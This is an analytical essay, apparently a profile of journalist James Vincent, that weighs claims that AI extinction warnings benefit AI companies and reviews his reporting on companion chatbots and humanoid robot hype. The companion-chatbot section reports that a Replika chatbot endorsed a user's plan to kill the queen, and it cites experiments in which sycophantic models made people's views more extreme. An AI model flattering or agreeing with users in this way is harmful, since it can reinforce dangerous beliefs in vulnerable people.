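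In a 2025 chapter on AGI, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, gives the fullest version of the argument that extinction warnings serve AI companies. It says the people most vocal about existential risk "have done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. It argues that such warnings make flawed systems seem all-powerful, encourage more people to adopt them, reinforce the idea of an arms race with China, and reduce policy to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

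Warnings of extinction might serve AI companies by advertising AI, steering regulation in the companies' favor, or drawing attention away from present harms. Vincent came close to making only the last of these claims, and in a mild form. He wanted governments to scrutinize AI companies, but he did not argue that talk of extinction would get those companies the laws they like. He leaned against the advertising claim, since he described the pause letter as opposition to the industry.

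### Do warnings advertise AI?

Some of the people who signed the extinction statement had a commercial interest in AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at the top of its list of notable signatories. But the list also includes professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, a former president of Estonia, and Andrew Barto, an author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Most of them would gain little from a rise in OpenAI's valuation. Meta's leaders, who had as much reason as anyone to want free publicity for AI, did not sign.

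This is good evidence against Baker's version, in which the signatories were knowingly promoting themselves. Some skeptics also reject that version. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, calls the evidence that AGI is approaching flimsy, but says the people who worry about it are not "cynics and frauds".

It is weaker evidence against AI Now, whose claim is mainly about effects. A sincere warning from a climate scientist could still make a chatbot look more impressive. But AI Now doesn't measure this effect, for example by surveying investors or customers. Investment did soar after 2023, reaching $252.3 billion worldwide in 2024, according to figures Bender cites. She attributes this to how well chatbots imitate conversation, which seems a more likely cause than a 22-word statement about extinction.

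Google's treatment of Gebru fits the theory better. The company objected to a paper about bias, cost and misleading text, and two and a half years later the head of its AI lab signed a statement about extinction. A company may well find a distant, spectacular danger easier to discuss than a defect in the product it is selling now. But this is one company, and different people made the two decisions.

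The theory also depends on the warnings being exaggerated. AI Now could cite a survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. After the results of 2026, it is still accurate to call the systems "flawed", but their flaws are no longer much reason to think they are weak. A warning can also be true even if it helps a company, so the benefit isn't evidence either way.

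### Do they steer regulation?

On May 16, 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. This proposal is the critics' best evidence, because a company that already has lawyers, money and a leading model might welcome a license that newcomers would find harder to get.

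The next month, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) that the company had made a different case to European officials. In 2022, while the EU was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a category that brings strict legal duties. Together, these episodes suggest that OpenAI preferred rules for future systems to rules for its current ones. But in Europe it lobbied by playing down the danger. The documents show that OpenAI wanted lighter duties, but not that it used fear of extinction to get them.

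By 2026 the proposals were more demanding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation that would place evaluators inside frontier labs and let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would bend the rules to their own advantage.

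Anthropic could gain from its own plan, because compliance costs hurt rich companies least and a compulsory wait would hold back a rival about to overtake it. But the rules are aimed at frontier labs, so they would spare most small competitors, and few companies trying to capture a regulator would start by offering it the power to stop their main project. Sacks's charge looks weak against this plan, though it looks stronger against a licensing scheme whose details the leading labs write.

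Sacks and AI Now also disagree about the effect of the warnings. Sacks thinks alarm is producing too much regulation. AI Now wants more regulation and complains that talk of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". The same talk seems unlikely to have both effects on the same government.

*Pacing the Frontier* comes from employees of AI companies and is a difficult case for anyone who thinks warnings are a business strategy. Many people at these companies hold shares, so a slower industry could cost them money. However, the employees asked for tools that would make pacing possible, which is a smaller request than slowing down now.

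Warnings of extinction also haven't won Anthropic and OpenAI gentle treatment from the US Federal Trade Commission. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and the company said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Nobody has shown that the warnings led to the investigation.

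### Do they crowd out present harms?

Barbara Grosz had already complained in 2018, without offering evidence, that worry about AGI was a distraction. Later evidence goes against her. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025) describes three preregistered online experiments that the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

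The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. In all three experiments, people were already much more worried about the immediate harms. If attention were fixed, so that worrying about one danger left less for others, the headlines should have lowered concern about bias and misinformation.

That answers the claim about the general public, at least for brief exposure to headlines. It doesn't cover a Senate committee with time for three hearings or an editor with one reporter on the subject. A lawmaker can worry about both wrongful arrests and extinction and still write only one bill. Salvaggio thinks the existential risk movement has been "much more persuasive to lawmakers and journalists" than skeptics have, partly because decades of science fiction prepared the audience. He bases this on his own experience of policy meetings.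 A proper test would count hearings, laws, research grants and news stories about present harms before and after the warnings of 2023. It would also have to estimate what those counts would have been without the warnings, which is harder.

The people behind the extinction statement also called for attention to present harms. The Center for AI Safety described addressing them as "crucial" in the same press release, and Popular Science quoted its director, Dan Hendrycks, as calling it reckless to ignore them. Such assurances are easy to give, and the FTC's investigation is better evidence that present harms still get attention. It reportedly covers privacy policies as well as safety incidents, so one regulator is pursuing ordinary consumer problems while extinction is in the news. Vincent's column on ChatGPT's false answers, published on the same day as the extinction statement, is a smaller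 example.

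## What has he written about AI hype since leaving The Verge?

Since leaving The Verge, Vincent has written at length about two kinds of machine that imitate people. "Horny Robot Baby Voice" (London Review of Books, October 2024) is about companion chatbots, and "Kicking Robots" (Harper's Magazine, December 2025) is about humanoid robots. The first mentions superintelligence, mainly as something people believe in. The second is about a more ordinary kind of hype, in which companies promise products long before they can make them work.

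### Companion chatbots

The essay opens with Jaswant Chail, whom guards found in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas morning 2021. Chail, then 19, was wearing a homemade mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he told them he was there to kill the queen. Simanaitis (2024), in *Chatbots*, quotes Vincent's account of the evidence that emerged at the trial. Chail had exchanged more than five thousand messages with Sarai, his "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika. When he told Sarai he believed his purpose was to assassinate the queen, the chatbot replied, "That's very wise." He asked whether he would be able to do it, and Sarai said he would.

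Vincent concluded that "realness isn't a settled quality" and that a chatbot's messages can change minds "as any form of writing does". McCarty (2024), in *what chatbots chat you into*, shared these lines with an email list for digital humanities scholars. In a reply with the same title, Smithers (2024) objected that only humans write, that machines merely generate text, and that people change their own minds. He may be right about the word "writing", but generated text can still influence people who change their own minds, just as a faulty thermometer can influence someone who changes their plans. The experiments on sycophancy, in which agreeable models made people's views more extreme, also support Vincent.

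Chail is a weaker example than those experiments. In the exchange Vincent quotes, Sarai approves of a purpose he already has rather than changing his mind. He was also seriously ill. Vincent reports that Chail had heard voices and talked to "angels" from a young age, took Sarai for one of them, and lost contact with them all after he received antipsychotic medication. The court jailed him for nine years for treason. Replika advertised partners who were docile and agreeable, or feisty if the user preferred, and a partner designed to agree was especially bad for someone in his condition.

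Vincent thought that people who aren't ill form these attachments too. He wrote that "humans need surprisingly little persuasion to invest time and emotion in machines". He returned to ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot from his mirror column, and this time explained its tricks. It had stock replies such as "Can you elaborate on that?" and could turn a user's statement into a question, so a remark about a domineering mother produced a question about why the user thought so. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him program it for months, but when she first tried it, she typed a few comments and asked him to leave the room.

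The secretary knew ELIZA was a program, so reminding people that they are talking to one may not do much to prevent attachment. Her story also suggests a kinder reading of Roose and Thompson than the mirror column's, since people can respond to a program as a person even when they know what it is.

In 2023 he had written that such illusions benefit "no one", but the 2024 essay describes companies that sell them, including startups that train chatbots on a dead relative's texts and emails. As Simanaitis summarizes it, many of the apps are free or cheap at first and then push users toward paid content. In a passage that McCarty quotes, Vincent attributed the harshest charge to opponents of AI mysticism, who say the companies that own the programs exploit people's emotional attachments for money. His own example of Siri, which distracts people from its shortcomings with flashes of personality,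 suggests that he largely agreed.

The market has grown since then. Vincent reported that Replika had more than two million users. Dear's *Cuddling up to the computer* gives the company's current figure as more than 40 million, though the two numbers may not count the same thing. Dear also cites a sample from the UK's AI Security Institute in which a third of people had used AI for emotional support and social interaction, and nearly a tenth of the whole sample did so weekly. These figures don't measure how often the habit does harm.

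Vincent discussed superintelligence in a passage about the mysticism around AI, which he said borrows ideas of transcendence and salvation. He wrote that some "pro-AI thinkers" want to "re-enchant" the world, and that "true believers" see superintelligent AI as a new form of life that "might even supplant humanity as the dominant species on the planet". Their opponents, he wrote, reply that AI systems are "ultimately just circuitry".

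The people who signed the extinction statement fit neither group, since they took the possibility seriously and wanted to prevent it. Vincent was describing a quarrel about what AI is, but the danger depends on what it can do. The opponents' reply therefore doesn't address the signers' concern, because a machine that is only circuitry could still supplant humanity.

### What he saw of the robots

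For the Harper's report, Vincent visited humanoid robot companies and saw robots from two of the leading American ones. Agility Robotics builds warehouse robots with backward-facing knees. Apptronik's robot, Apollo, is more general-purpose, stands upright and has roughly human proportions. Vincent said in Vox's *Are humanoid robots all hype?* (2026) that he had shaken hands with robots and played rock paper scissors, but that he really wanted to kick one.

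Apptronik refused to let him. Its staff instead gave him a broom handle with foam taped to the end, and told him to push harder when he prodded Apollo too gently. He thrust it into the robot's chest. Apollo staggered backward, swung its arms forward as if reaching out to him for help, then recovered its balance and trotted back to stand in front of him. Vincent told Science Friday that he was "awestruck" and that there had been "phenomenal progress" in humanoid robotics, with breakthroughs of a kind the field had not had for ten years.

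The shove showed that Apollo can keep its balance but gave very little evidence about whether it can do a job. Vincent borrowed the term "blind gymnast" from Nvidia's director of robotics for a robot that can do a perfect backflip but can't adapt to the room it is in.

Vincent also warned that companies edit their videos selectively, and that a person with a virtual reality headset and controllers may be operating the robot from elsewhere. Selective editing can give a false impression even when all the footage is genuine. SSRC's *Behind the Curtain* describes an example from inside a laboratory. A team cheered when its robot finally completed a task, and that success became one second of the demonstration video. The video left out months of failed attempts and the engineers who had guided the robot's movements by hand, arranged the space to suit its limits, or done the work for it.

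Reporters have trouble checking robotics companies' claims for themselves. In Vincent and Sherrill's *Human(oid) Potential*, an interview for the Harper's website, Matthew Sherrill recalled Vincent's remark that technology executives had become increasingly cagey, or even antagonistic, toward journalists over his decade of reporting. Sherrill thought this seemed especially true in robotics. A writer who visited 1X Technologies, which makes a home robot called Neo, for The New Yorker's *Robot Revolution* (2026) had to cover a phone camera with a sticker and talk their way out of signing a nondisclosure agreement. Vincent got closer to the machines than most people do, but he too tested Apollo on its maker's terms.

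### Why the hype pays

Vincent mainly attributes the flattering videos to robot companies' need for investors, which he thinks also helps explain why the robots look like people. The companies usually argue that the world already has stairs, levers and door handles, so a machine with legs and hands can work in it without expensive changes. Vincent thought the human form did suit some warehouse work, such as squeezing along narrow aisles and lifting heavy objects to high shelves. But he was also persuaded that a humanoid has a "mystique" that attracts money, because someone who is a little frightened by watching one move may decide to invest in it.

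He also suspected an older motive, and told Science Friday that the first automatons, loosely speaking, were ancient Egyptian statues of gods that people moved with string. *Its Rolling Furious Eyes*, his earlier essay on automata for the London Review of Books, is about how people saw such machines before the Enlightenment. The claim about investors is easier to test than the one about an older motive.

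Figure AI has raised $1.75 billion, Apptronik $767 million and Agility $641 million, according to Asplund's *Figure vs Apptronik vs Agility Robotics*. Investors valued the three together at about $46 billion, most of it for Figure. *My new neighbors are robots* reported that Barclays Research forecast a $200 billion industry by 2035, though only "under the most optimistic scenarios".

None of this proves that the videos brought in the money. Investors can ask for private demonstrations and technical data, and some may be betting on a future shortage of factory workers. A better test would compare companies that release spectacular videos with similar companies that don't. The closest thing to such a test in Vincent's earlier coverage is the MMC study of AI startups, whose funding figures showed only a correlation.

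Investors also have a more respectable reason for optimism, which Vincent explained on the same program. Language models improved enormously when companies gave them more data and computing power, and robot makers hope the same approach will bring their own "ChatGPT moment". But nobody has a collection of recorded physical movement to match the amount of text in the world. 1X plans to put Neo in people's homes with human operators controlling it remotely, then use the recordings to train an AI that can take over. The company therefore has to sell the robot before it can work on its own, because the training data will come from customers' homes. Vincent asked many engineers whether this would work and found "no clear answer". Some expected more detailed data, including touch, to be enough, while others doubted that what worked for language models would work for robots at all.

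### A robot in the home

In a passage of the Harper's report quoted by Longreads, Vincent argued that a chatbot's mistakes usually do limited harm but a domestic robot's could be catastrophic. A robot asked for a cup of tea might pour boiling water into the baby's cup, or it might start the washing machine with the cat inside. Its cameras, microphones and sensors could also attract hackers, and its makers would need remote access to fix it, which an attacker could use to control the robot.

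Vincent's own essay on Chail shows why "usually" is an important qualification, since a chatbot can contribute to something terrible. But the comparison is fair for chatbots that only talk, because a person has to act on what they say, and that person or someone else has a chance to prevent the harm. A robot that misunderstands an instruction can do the damage itself within seconds.

Some of the strongest doubts in the report came from inside the industry. Scott Kuindersma of Boston Dynamics, which makes walking robots, called domestic humanoids "a very high uncertainty prediction for me". Marc Theermann, the company's chief strategy officer, was not sure his colleagues believed in humanoids in the home "in the foreseeable future". Boston Dynamics concentrates on industrial customers, so its staff lose little by doubting a rival's home robot, but they know the engineering and also benefit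 from general excitement about humanoids.

Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* gives a technical reason for the same doubt. Self-driving cars needed massive amounts of data to work as well as they do, and homes vary far more than highways. Many engineers therefore give a robot one job in a controlled space. Vincent likewise expected humanoids to succeed first in warehouses, where most of the work is moving things from one place to another.

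### How many humanoids have jobs?

In December 2025 Vincent estimated that American companies had "maybe a dozen or so" humanoid robots deployed in factories, though he admitted that a good figure was hard to get because the companies said so little. For comparison, factories around the world install about half a million ordinary industrial robots a year, mostly large arms that weld, paint and lift. He also thought news reports confused different kinds of robots. The New York Times had described an Amazon plan to replace half a million warehouse workers with robots, but Vincent said the vast majority of those robots would be wheeled machines that look like coffee tables and carry shelves.

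That interview discussed the threat to people's jobs, not AGI or extinction. Vincent said humanoids would not take anyone's job "this year, next year", meaning 2025 or 2026. He had once complained that claims about superintelligence were "essentially unfalsifiable". Promises about robots are much easier to check, and some have already failed. Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* cites Elon Musk's prediction that Tesla would use its Optimus robots in its car factories by 2025 and make them for other companies by 2026. It reports that none were doing meaningful work in Tesla's factories and that Tesla had delivered none. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said "this year" when asked when humanoids would match human ability.

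Optimists can point to real deployments. NASA, which supported Apollo's development, reports that Apptronik's robots are helping people build Mercedes-Benz cars and more Apollos. It says Apollo can switch between "myriad tasks" and unload boxes as easily as anyone. Nick Paine, Apptronik's cofounder and chief technology officer, calls the robot the culmination of more than a decade of lessons. Vincent, who had spoken to Apptronik, said it and Agility were placing perhaps four or five robots at a site, not necessarily doing the most useful work. Both accounts can be true, since even a few robots on trial in a car factory are helping to build cars.

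In May 2026 Vox listed humanoids working as baggage handlers, waste sorters and traffic police. In July The New Yorker counted a dozen models due to go on sale. That is more variety than Vincent described, but it doesn't show how many hours the robots work without a human operator, or whether they cost less than the people they might replace. So far his short-term forecast looks right.

Rodney Brooks, who guessed in the 2018 survey that AGI would arrive in 2200, is more pessimistic than Vincent about how companies train humanoid robots. The notes to Vincent's February 2026 appearance on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us point listeners to Brooks's argument that today's humanoids won't learn to use their hands well, because human hands depend on a rich sense of touch and companies are training robots mainly on visual data. Vincent leaves open whether more data will solve the problem, whereas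 Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind. An expert interviewed for Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work* similarly observed that current machines can run and do backflips but can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables.

Most robotics researchers seem cautious too. Nautilus reported that 80 percent of the 3,000 people at a debate in the field said robots would not replace human workers soon. "Soon" is vague, and the interviewer wondered whether researchers had a professional interest in avoiding a backlash against hype. Expert caution has also failed before, as it did with Ford's panel on AGI. But language models could learn from existing text, while much of the physical data robots need does not exist yet. Vincent therefore has a better reason to say humanoid workers are "years out" than he had in 2018 to call AGI "a comfortable distance away".
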